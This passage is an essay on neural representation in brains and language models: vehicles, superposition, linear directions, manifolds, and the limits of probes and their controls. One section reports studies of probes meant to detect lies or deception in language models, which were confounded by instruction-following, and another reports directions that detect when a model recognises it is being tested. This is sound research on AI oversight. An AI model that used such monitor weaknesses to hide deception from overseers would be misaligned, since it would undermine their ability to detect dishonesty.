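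Human patients can describe what stimulation makes them experience, but the results are less consistent. Cicmil and Krug describe a patient with an electrode over a colour-sensitive area who reported seeing a "blue, purple colour" when researchers switched on the current. Recordings from the same electrode showed that the area responded most strongly to blue-purple. In one study, stimulation at two-thirds of the sites that respond to faces either produced hallucinations involving faces or stopped patients from naming familiar faces. In another, stimulation over a well-known face area produced either nothing or a simple spot of light.

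### Remembering a place that is no longer marked

MT responds while the dots are in view, so it is still receiving input from what it supposedly represents. Thomson and Piccinini's memory examples come closer to activity that stands in for something absent. In one task, a monkey stares at the centre of a screen while a spot flashes briefly elsewhere. After a delay of a second or more, the monkey has to look where the spot was. Most of the cells recorded in its prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, stay active throughout the delay, and different cells do so for different places.

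Such activity might be a memory of the spot or merely preparation for the eye movement. To distinguish the two, researchers trained monkeys to look towards the remembered place on some trials and in the opposite direction on others. In 59% of the cells, activity depended on where the spot had been, and in 25% it depended on the direction of the movement. Damage to the prefrontal cortex on one side impaired eye movements to remembered places on the opposite side of the visual field. But the monkeys could still look at a spot that stayed visible, so they hadn't simply lost control of their eyes.

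Another experiment produced a false memory. Researchers labelled the cells that were active while an animal explored a chamber, then used light to reactivate those cells while giving the animal a foot shock elsewhere. When they returned the animal to the first chamber, it froze in fear, although it had never been shocked there. If the reactivated cells stood in for the chamber during the shock, that would explain both why the animal came to fear that chamber and why its fear was mistaken.

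### Whether a relay would leave the same evidence

In *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, Krakauer and Ramsey argue that Pohl and colleagues repeat a common mistake, and that most of what neuroscientists present as evidence of neural representation is not evidence of it. They accept representations at higher, cognitive levels of analysis but see no compelling evidence that neural states function as representations. Their objection extends Ramsey's argument that receptors are only causal mediators. Evidence favours representation over mediation only if it shows how the rest of the system consumes the state.

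Ramsey's firing pin does as well as anything could on all four of Pohl and colleagues' dimensions, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. In a working gun, the pin's movement is perfectly sensitive and specific to the pull of the trigger and invariant to who pulls it, and blocking the pin stops the gun from firing. Pohl and colleagues can fairly reply that they set out to organise the evidence neuroscientists use, not to say what a representation is. But then strong evidence on all four dimensions isn't enough for representation in the demanding sense.

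Krakauer, a neurologist, holds that representations are what people use in deliberate thought, for instance to contemplate black holes, and that most intelligent behaviour doesn't use them. An arctic fox, he says, doesn't worry about what ice is. This is a much stricter standard than the one in Ramsey's original challenge, because Ramsey counts the groove in the driverless car as a stand-in even though it involves no deliberation.

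The stimulation experiments in MT narrow the options. Baker and colleagues contrast a stroke that disturbs a frog's hunting with stimulation that makes it strike at a worm that isn't there. Both show that the affected cells matter, but only the stimulation produces behaviour suited to a particular situation that doesn't exist. Stimulating MT does this too, because the monkey answers as if the dots were moving in the cells' preferred direction. Still, a relay from motion to judgement could also produce this result. Similarly, when an electrician sends a current through a doorbell's wire, the bell rings as if somebody were at the door.

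The memory experiments are harder to explain by a relay. In one version, the monkey sees a spot, waits, and then sees a second spot in the same place or a different one. After another delay, a green square and a blue square appear, and the monkey has to look at the green one if the places matched and the blue one if they didn't. During the first delay, the monkey can't yet know where it will have to look. Some internal state has to retain the first spot's location so that it can be compared with the second. This comparison works like a consumer in Gładziejewski's sense, since it succeeds only if the retained state matches the location of the first spot, which is no longer visible. A more decisive experiment would alter the retained state during the first delay, as if the spot had been elsewhere, and test whether the monkey then reported a match when the second spot appeared at that new location.

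### Whether recordings show structure

Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, argues that recordings do not show the kind of representation that mechanistic explanation needs. Some philosophers hold that only structural representations can be parts of mechanisms, because only their content is determined by the same physical form that gives the vehicle its causal effects. If they are parts of neural mechanisms, neuroscientists should be able to find their vehicles just as they find other parts. Facchin looks for them in reports on single neurons, cortical maps and the space of a population's possible activity patterns. He concludes that none of these meets Gładziejewski's conditions, so those who want both mechanisms and representations must give up one of them.

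Facchin compares a vehicle that breaks the one-to-one mapping to a map on which one dot stands for both Paris and Rome. A single MT cell has no obvious inner parts that could match anything. A sheet of MT cells does have parts, and neighbouring cells prefer similar directions, but this doesn't show that later processes use the fact that two cells are neighbours. The stimulation experiments don't show this either, because they changed the cells' activity but not their arrangement.

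This is a good reason not to call MT a map in the demanding sense just because scientists can draw a map of it. But it counts against representation in general only if structure is the only way a vehicle's content can matter in a mechanism. Shea, for example, also allows a state to represent through a correlation that explains the system's success. On that view, the experiments on MT could support a claim of representation without showing a structural match.

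### Observation and inference

Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, objects to Thomson and Piccinini's claim that neuroscientists observe representations. The most common brain scans measure changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer neural activity using statistics and assumptions about the task. Drayson compares this to detecting rain by looking at puddles. An electrode in a single cell gives more direct access to neural activity, but not all neural activity is representational. To decide that some of it is, Thomson and Piccinini have to apply their criteria of content and function, which belong to a theory of representation.

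Manipulating brain activity does not avoid the problem. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that physicists can believe in electrons without relying on any particular theory of them, because they use electrons as tools to change other things. "If you can spray them, they are real," he wrote. Drayson agrees that experimenters who stimulate MT directly manipulate something real, namely the activity of cells. But someone who denies that there are neural representations can accept every effect of the current on the monkey's choices. The experimenters detect changes in firing and behaviour, and the claim that the firing has the content "motion to the left" is an interpretation of those changes.

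Drayson's argument shows that the case for representation is an inference to the best explanation, like the case for many other things scientists haven't observed. The interpretation could still be right, and even well supported. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa defends such inferences. With Drew Headley, he has examined how neuroscientists established that ions moving across a cell's membrane produce its electrical pulses. Researchers could intervene on the whole cell but couldn't detect the ions moving, so they inferred the movements from how well these explained the measurements. If such reasoning is good enough for ions, there is no general objection to using it for representations. But it supports representation only where rival explanations, including a relay, do worse.

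Thomson and Piccinini rely on an inference too when they discuss memory. They appeal to the principle that information can only be lost along a chain of causes. If a stimulus X affects behaviour Z only through an inner state Y, then

I(X; Y) ≥ I(X; Z)

Suppose the spot in the memory task is equally likely to appear in any of eight places, and the monkey always looks at the right one. Its behaviour then carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the spot's location, so something inside the monkey must have carried at least three bits throughout the delay, even if nobody has found the cells responsible. Similarly, some young songbirds hear an adult's song months before they begin to sing, and don't rehearse it in between. Since they later learn to reproduce the song, they must have stored information about it in the meantime.

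This inference is secure, but it supports only a Level 1 claim. The inequality also holds for a firing pin, which must carry at least as much information about the trigger as the shot does. To show that the monkey has a stand-in for the vanished spot, researchers also need evidence of what the rest of its brain does with the stored information.

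## Which part of a neural network carries the content

Researchers can record every number that an artificial network computes, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but they still have to work out which of those numbers, singly or together, make up a vehicle. The candidates are single neurons (also called units), directions, clusters, curved surfaces and whole patterns of activations. We can describe the same activation vectors in any of these terms, so a neat description is weak evidence that we have found the vehicle. A candidate is a working part of the mechanism only if later steps depend on it. Changing the candidate should change how those steps handle its target, and changing other aspects of the activations should not.

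Researchers use the word "feature" both for properties of the input and for the vehicles inside a network, which makes it harder to ask which part carries the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate two questions that this usage conflates: what a model represents, and which parts of it do the representing. Someone might know that an image classifier represents dogs without knowing which part does so, or find a direction in its activations that the classifier relies on without knowing what that direction represents.

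### Three properties in two neurons

The simplest proposal is that each neuron represents one property. A neuron that is active only for pictures with fur would be a working part of the network if later layers used its value to deal with fur. But a network may need to keep track of more properties than it has neurons. The paper *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can do this by giving each property a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap, which is called *superposition*.

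Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to register three properties of a picture: fur, wheels and writing. Each property gets a direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

fur = (1, 0)

wheels = (−0.5, 0.87)

writing = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation vector is the sum of the directions for the properties the picture has. To recover a property, the next layer takes the dot product of this vector with the property's direction and replaces any negative result with zero. For a picture with only wheels, the dot product is 1 for wheels and −0.5 for each of the other two properties, so the next layer gets 1, 0 and 0.

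| Picture contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Fur | Wheels | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Writing | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur and wheels | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method works perfectly when a picture has only one of the three properties. When a picture has two, the results are half as large, and when it has all three, the results are the same as for a picture with none. These errors matter little if the properties are rare. If each independently occurs in 1% of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures with any of the properties have more than one.

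Neither neuron represents a single property. The first helps register all three properties and has the same value for wheels as for writing, while the second helps register both wheels and writing. If we rotated the three directions and the next layer's weights together by 45 degrees, every picture with a single property would produce new values in the neurons, but the dot products, and so the network's answers, would stay the same. The mechanism therefore depends on the angles between the directions, not on what either neuron does by itself. A direction is a working part because the next layer computes with it. Moving the vector along the fur direction changes the result for fur, while moving it at right angles does not.

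This argument doesn't rule out single neurons in the many layers that apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, because rotating the directions there would usually change the output. A neuron in such a layer is more plausibly a working part, although it may still respond to several unrelated properties.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of properties a layer holds can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even if later steps must recover them linearly. A layer is limited by how many properties are present together. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of that number for a single linear map to recover every combination.

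### The linear representation hypothesis

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent properties of the input as directions. The strong version is that all the properties a network uses have directions, and the weak version is that some do. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 new papers used the phrase in 2023 and 447 did in 2025.

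Early evidence came from word vectors. In 2013, researchers found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if adding one fixed vector turned a male word into its female counterpart. But the pattern was inconsistent. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger one.

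Later studies have found directions in language models for the sentiment of a film review, the political slant of a text and the latitude of a city. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, strengthening one direction made the model write about the Golden Gate Bridge. Whether a linear formula captures a relation also seems to depend on how often its terms occur together in the training data. In two models, such a formula worked for common pairings, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

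One reason to expect such directions is that networks consist largely of linear steps, so a property that lies along a direction is easy for the next layer to use. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives this argument but judges a strong version of the hypothesis "almost certainly false" for current language models. Lee and colleagues note that the mathematical arguments for directions cover only a network's last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, a mismatch that nobody has explained.

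The weak version has the opposite problem, since its defenders can dismiss any exception as not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, property and set of inputs for each claim. Researchers should also specify whether they are claiming that a linear formula can recover the property from the activations or that the model uses the direction to produce its output. A trained probe directly tests only the first kind of claim.

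### Clusters as vehicles

An older proposal comes from *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, where Shea (2007) argues that the vehicles are clusters of vectors in activation space. NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce written English, illustrates this. Its trainers specified only the sounds it should produce, but when they examined its middle layer, they found the activation vectors for vowels in one part of the space and those for consonants in another.

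Shea wanted vehicles that could explain how a network correctly handles inputs that weren't in its training data. Individual activation vectors can't explain this, because a new input produces a new vector. But that vector often falls into a cluster formed by training examples, and later layers then process it as they processed those examples. If this keeps producing correct answers, the new input presumably shares some task-relevant property with those examples, and the cluster represents that property. When an input without the property falls into the cluster, the network misrepresents it.

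A cluster is a working part if later steps respond in the same way to every vector inside it and differently to vectors outside. Vectors that are close together don't always meet this condition, because a later layer can magnify a small difference in one direction and ignore a large one in another. Clusters are also inefficient for representing properties that combine freely. Twenty properties that can each be present or absent need 20 directions but over a million clusters, one for each combination. Clusters seem better suited to tasks that sort inputs into a few mutually exclusive kinds.

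### Curved surfaces

Most of the known exceptions to the strong hypothesis are properties whose values form an order or a cycle. Lee and colleagues list studies in which language models represent days of the week on a circle and the numbers in an addition problem on a spiral. Because a circle lies in a plane, two directions together can identify the day, but no single direction can.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the vector has a length of 0.22, so it is near the centre, where there is no day. Halfway around the arc, it is between Tuesday and Wednesday. If the circle is only a convenient way to draw the data, the choice of route shouldn't affect the model's outputs. Feucht and Sarfati (2026) tested this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*,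 using tasks with cyclic and sequential structure. Moving activations along the curve took the model's outputs through a natural series of answers, while moving them along straight lines produced unnatural outputs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports similarly smooth changes for colours and temperatures.

The most detailed case comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens, not letters, but it has to track how many characters the line already contains. A linear formula applied to the activations accounted for 98.5% of the variation in this count. When the researchers averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of its variation took six dimensions. The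 accuracy of the linear formula therefore doesn't show that the model represents the count along a single direction.

The model uses the curve to compare the current count with the width of the line. Some of its attention steps rotate the curve for the count against a similar curve for the width, so that the dot product is large when the two numbers differ by a certain amount. The single direction found by the linear formula couldn't support this comparison, because the dot product of two positions a and b on a straight line through the origin is a × b, which keeps growing as b grows. For two points on a circle, at angles α and β, the dot product is cos(α − β), which is greatest when the angles match. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that lay in the six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model changed where it broke the line.

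### Relations between vectors and the question of format

A whole pattern of activations is the hardest candidate to treat as a working part. It includes the vectors for all the inputs of a task, but the network processes those inputs separately, so no later step receives the whole pattern. The pattern may describe the range of states a network can be in, but it would be a working part only if a later step received several of its vectors at once and used the relations among them.

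Attention compares tokens within a text by computing dot products between their vectors. Mallory therefore counts the distances between these vectors as vehicles, along with directions. He argues that looking for a single kind of vehicle in a language model is a mistake, as it would be in English, where words refer to things, whole sentences are true or false, and other devices mark a sentence as a question or a command. He also distinguishes what a network's weights store from what its activation vectors represent about the current input.

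Mallory is also a pluralist about *format*, the way vehicles are structured. The number that identifies a token may be an arbitrary label, a vector may vary with what it represents, and relations between vectors may represent relations between things. Which format a vehicle has depends on the network's operations. If engineers add dimensions to a vector but no step that is sensitive to them, the extra dimensions represent nothing.

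Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, thinks the formats available to language models are much simpler than ours. He defines a format by what one can do to its instances and what stays the same when one does it. A list has an order, unlike a set, and a tree or graph has more structure than a list. He assumes human language needs a format like a tree or graph.

His argument starts from the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Without any restriction on which tokens can affect which, a transformer T has the property

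T(PX) = P T(X)

where X is the list of input vectors and P puts them in a different order. Reordering the inputs just reorders the outputs, so Klein compares the format to a bag of Scrabble tiles. Word order makes a difference only because engineers add information about position to each vector. Most language models also prevent later tokens from affecting the vectors of earlier ones. This gives the tokens an order, but Klein thinks it also rules out anything richer. In "To fish, you need a rod", "fish" is a verb, while in "To fish, you are a giant" it is a noun. Only the later words settle which it is, and by then the model can't revise its vector for "fish".

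Klein concedes that this argument isn't conclusive, and says he isn't entirely happy with the draft. A later vector could contain the structure of the whole sentence so far, and he rejects this possibility only because he sees no obvious way for a transformer to do it. Superposition makes it more plausible, since one vector can store many properties. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that for some families of tasks, a network must be wider to compute the answers than to store them.

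Klein's symmetries concern how the vectors are arranged and don't determine how much structure each vector has. The curve for character counts is structure within vectors, and attention operates on it. Klein also concludes only that the formats are simple. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise his view, language models can still represent complex causal and linguistic structures. Similarly, a photograph of a family tree shows who descends from whom, even though nobody can add a cousin to it and have the other relations update.

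### Whether full access settles the matter

Neuroscientists face the same question about memory. Mace's *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* describes two ways they fail to identify the vehicle of a memory. *Vehicle disjunctivism* is uncertainty about whether the vehicle is, for example, molecules, the connections between cells, or groups of cells. *Vehicle indefinity* is uncertainty about where a candidate begins and ends. If a group of cells stores a memory and we leave out a few, it isn't clear whether we have a better estimate of the same vehicle or have picked out a different vehicle.

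Mace attributes disjunctivism partly to crude interventions, which change several things in a brain at once. Researchers with full access to an artificial network can avoid this problem by running the same input twice and changing a single number the second time. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues describe the character count in four ways: as a curve, as a six-dimensional space, as the outputs of 150 classifiers, and as ten overlapping directions that are each active for a range of counts, rather like place cells. They regard these as complementary views of one object, which seems fair because all four describe the same activations, whereas a molecule and a group of cells are different things. To choose between the four descriptions, we would have to find out which differences the network's later steps respond to.

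Indefinity is harder to resolve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in the curve, but nothing in the network sets the cutoff at six. The ten directions came from a sparse dictionary, a list of directions that a second network learns so that it can rebuild each activation vector from a few of them. Researchers choose the length of the list, and Williams and colleagues note that such choices determine whether the method finds fewer, broader directions or more, narrower ones. They doubt that there is one true way to divide up a network, and think different divisions may suit different purposes. However, if removing a seventh dimension made no difference to where the model broke its lines, the exact boundary would hardly affect an explanation of line-breaking.

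Finding the same vehicle in two systems is also difficult. According to Mace's *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, the evidence that a vehicle is real depends on identifying it again in other brains and with other methods. Neuroscientists do this by averaging and ignoring detail, which Mace thinks is good scientific practice but doesn't show that the vehicles are real. The directions in two copies of the fur, wheels and writing network could be rotated by different amounts, so that even perfect recordings would show different numbers for the same picture. We could still match the directions by the angles between them and by what the next layer computes from each. Such a match relies partly on function, so researchers can't identify the vehicles before asking what they do.

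## What a trained probe can and cannot show

BERT, a language model from 2018, can learn to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses this example to ask what would make this explanation true. Something inside BERT would have to represent words' parts of speech and misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb.

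### Harding's setting

Harding divides a system into two parts. The first turns an input s, such as a sentence, into an activation vector h(s), which the second uses to produce the output. In a language model, the division can fall at any layer. The system performs a *task*, which is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. A *property* Z varies across the inputs, such as whether a certain word is a noun or a verb, and each input has a true label for it.

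For Harding, the vehicle is the whole pattern of activations, since a single vector carries information about the input only because other inputs would have produced different vectors.

Harding proposes three criteria for a pattern to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property (Information), the system must use that information to perform the task (Use), and it must be possible for the pattern to represent the property incorrectly (Misrepresentation). She offers these as components that different theories of representation can share, not as a definition. A probe is enough to test for Information, but testing for Use or Misrepresentation involves changing the activations.

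### From a probe's loss to an amount of information

A probe takes an activation vector and returns a probability for each label. Researchers train it by running the network on labelled inputs and adjusting the probe's weights, but not the network's, to reduce the probe's *cross-entropy loss*. For one input, this loss is −log₂ of the probability the probe gives the true label. The loss is zero if that probability is 1, and one bit if it is ½. Researchers then test the probe on new inputs, because it could do well on the training inputs by memorising them.

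Harding calls a probe successful if its average loss on the test inputs is below some threshold. On her account, a pattern carries information about a property if and only if researchers can find a successful probe for it. This relies on a result that Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use to connect a probe's loss to mutual information. A probe's expected loss is the sum of two terms:

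expected loss = H(Z | h) + D

H(Z | h) is the uncertainty about the property that would remain for someone who made perfect use of the vector. D is the extra loss that arises because the probe's probabilities differ from the true ones. It can't be negative, because no probabilities do better on average than the true ones. H(Z | h) is therefore no larger than the expected loss, so

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − expected loss

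If nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits about the part of speech. A probe that always gave the true label a probability of about 0.87 would have this loss. A better probe, with a loss of 0.05 bits, would raise the minimum to 0.95 bits without any change in the network. Researchers can only estimate the expected loss from a finite test set.

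A probe can have a high loss even when the activations contain the information. Suppose one neuron is active for pictures with fur and another for pictures with wheels, and all four combinations are equally common. Together, the two neurons determine whether a picture has exactly one of these properties. But a linear probe can only weight the activations and add them up, so the best it can do is give each answer a probability of ½. Its loss is then one bit, which guarantees a minimum of zero bits of information, although the neurons carry one bit.

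A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), non-linear probes outperformed every linear probe at detecting whether answers were correct, at every layer of all three language models.

### When the probe does the work

A probe with a hidden layer could solve the fur-and-wheels problem by combining the two neurons itself, even if the network never computes whether a picture has exactly one of the properties. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this worry about probes for grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asking whether high accuracy shows that a network encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task.

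Pimentel and colleagues reply that, in terms of mutual information, there is no difference. The best probe gives the tightest bound, so researchers should always use the best one they can train, however complex it is. But the same mathematics implies that finding information in BERT's vectors means little. BERT can only lose information when it turns a sentence into vectors, so the vectors can't contain more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. BERT also almost certainly produces different vectors for different sentences, in which case the vectors contain just as much.

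By this measure, processing the sentence has achieved nothing. Processing does change how easily a later step can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues think the field needs a formal account of that ease. Without some limit on the probe, Harding's Information criterion is therefore very easy to meet.

### Random labels and smaller probes

Hewitt and Liang tested how well a probe does when there is no linguistic structure to find. They probed ELMo, a language network from 2018, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For their *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. To do well on the control task, a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

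| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units could memorise almost any assignment of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units made memorising harder and barely affected accuracy on the real tags. Training on fewer sentences also helped with this task, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

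Selectivity can change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer and that the probe uses a word's identity to guess its tag.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, instead of tuning the probe's size. This number rises when the probe has to be complicated or needs many examples. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites one layer where accuracy was 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The real tags took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470, so the number of bits separated the tasks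 far better than accuracy did.

Low selectivity on a control task can reflect how easily each word can be identified from the activations, as well as how powerful the probe is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the same probes ran on a randomised model. This is evidence against Hewitt and Liang's assumption that success on random tags could come only from the probe.

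Researchers still use such controls, adapting the random labels to the shortcut they want to exclude. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes that distinguish internal states associated with success on a question from those associated with failure. Success was more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged.

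The study scored its probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. All 50 main probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they evidently used information other than position.

### Untrained networks

Another way to put a probe's score in context is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, did this with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. When they trained the probes on all the available data, the untrained network scored only 3 percentage points below the best trained one on parts of speech, and 8 points below on a more detailed set of grammatical tags. With 1% of the data, it scored below every trained network and below a rule that gave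 each word its most common tag.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of training data could recover the neighbouring words from a vector and memorise which combinations went with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify neighbouring words, and these probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. Random weights transform the words of a sentence but preserve information about them, which a probe can learn to extract.

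*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The test compares a trained network with B randomised copies of it. If k of the copies give a probe at least as good a score as the trained network does, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. When the researchers probed BERT for the sentiment of film reviews, every layer did better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. When they probed for parts of speech, only the middle layers were statistically distinguishable from the copies.

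The paper also tested whether a probe could predict where places are from a small language model's activations. The model's starting vectors, before any layer had processed them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers increased it slightly. So the layers learned something about location, but most of what the probe found was already in the starting vectors, which are also learned in training.

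In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg make a similar comparison part of their definition. They count a world model as learned only if the same simple kind of probe fails on the network's raw input. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography and social relations.

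Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with the identity of the word alone. They found that the vectors contained extra information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, since most words are not very ambiguous. In a task on the grammatical relations between words, the vectors did better in every language, but by at most 12%.

These baselines measure what a network adds to its input, but they don't show whether the network uses the property. A network that does no better than its baseline may still rely on information that was already in the input.

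### Properties that go together

A probe can pass both kinds of control and still respond to the wrong property. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to detect correct medical answers. Shuffling the labels lowered their average AUROC from 0.710–0.770 to 0.488, and the paper concludes that the probes were detecting correctness rather than spurious structure.

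A probe whose score falls to chance when its labels are shuffled may still be detecting something other than the property it was trained to find. If correct answers tended to be longer, a probe could score well by measuring length, and shuffling the labels would ruin its score too. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gives a real example. Its probes for valid reasoning did well on cases like those in their training data and, as expected, fell to chance when the researchers randomised the labels. But on cases that had fooled the model, the probes with the real labels scored at chance or below.

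A better test uses data in which the target property no longer varies together with the properties that usually accompany it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception this way. Language models answered factual questions either as a helpful assistant or in a role such as a flat-earther. In Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes distinguished true answers from false ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94.

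But the false answers always followed an instruction to play a role, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the researchers put the true and false answers after the same instruction, some probes did much worse. The score of one that works by asking the model "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33, so it usually ranked false answers as more truthful than true ones. The score of another, trained on a much larger dataset, hardly changed.

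The researchers then tested cases where truth and obedience to instructions conflict. In one example, the model has to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance. The probe trained on the large dataset, which had coped with the role-playing, scored 0.03, apparently because it had learned to detect obedience.

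Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer falsely, so that following instructions no longer coincided with telling the truth. The probe scored 0.98 on the role-playing test with shared instructions, but they expect that other confounding properties remain. In a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all their tests for specific confounders but only 0.17 on the same role-playing test.

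Testing on data from a new source can also expose such shortcuts. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used probes on language models to predict how proficient a text's writer was. Average agreement with the true ratings fell from 0.587 to 0.379 on new collections of texts, apparently because the probes had relied on language and topic. *Excess Separability* recommends comparing a probe with the best classifier researchers can build from surface differences alone, as well as with random labels.

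Even the wording of a prompt can matter more than the model. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines a method for measuring whether models recognise that they are taking a test. Researchers subtract the average activations for prompts that suggest ordinary use from the average for prompts that announce a test, then measure how well the resulting direction separates new examples. The method has the same aim as a probe, although it doesn't involve training a classifier.

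Noël kept the tasks identical and tried 36 combinations of wording. Across four models of different sizes, one combination gave a correlation of +0.94 between size and score, and another gave −0.82. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Noël recommends using many wordings, because the models' ranking changes with the wording and more test items would barely help.

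### Locating information and modelling how the network reads it

Harding distinguishes two uses of a probe. The first is to locate information. Researchers train simple probes at many layers and choose the layers where they succeed for closer study. The second is to act as a *proxy* for the later part of the system, which means decoding the property in a way that the later part plausibly could.

A probe used as a proxy for a network's later layers has to respect the limits of those layers. Harding suggests requiring the probe to be no larger than necessary and to be linear, since there is evidence that networks often decode properties linearly. Better evidence about a particular network can override either requirement. She also interprets control tasks this way. If the later layers don't work by memorising a label for every word, a probe that can do so is a poor model of them.

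The right probe depends on what researchers want to learn, which largely resolves Hewitt and Liang's disagreement with Pimentel and colleagues. Researchers measuring how much information the activations carry should use the most accurate probe available. If they want to model how the network extracts that information, they should use a probe with the same limits as the network, even if it is less accurate.

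A probe can locate information well but be a poor proxy for the model's own representation of it. The linear probe for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one example, because the model uses a curve that no single direction could replace.

A probe is trained only to give the right labels, so it may decode them differently from the network. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that a probe's accuracy on a property didn't correlate with how important the property was to the network's task. They removed properties from the activations and measured the effect on the network's behaviour, which no probe can do by itself.

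## What interventions on activations add

Harding tests her other two criteria, Use and Misrepresentation, by changing an activation vector and checking what happens to the output.

### Removing information about number

Harding defines her tests using all the successful probes that could stand in for a network's later layers, because nobody knows exactly how those layers decode a property such as a noun's number. In the formulas below, h is the activation vector for one input, a(h) is the vector after the intervention, and g_Z is any of these probes for the property Z. H is the entropy of the probabilities that g_Z gives to the labels.

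The *ablate* condition is

H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h)) for every g_Z

In words, the intervention must make every proxy less certain about the property. The *control* condition concerns every other property Y:

D(g_Y(h), g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0 for every g_Y

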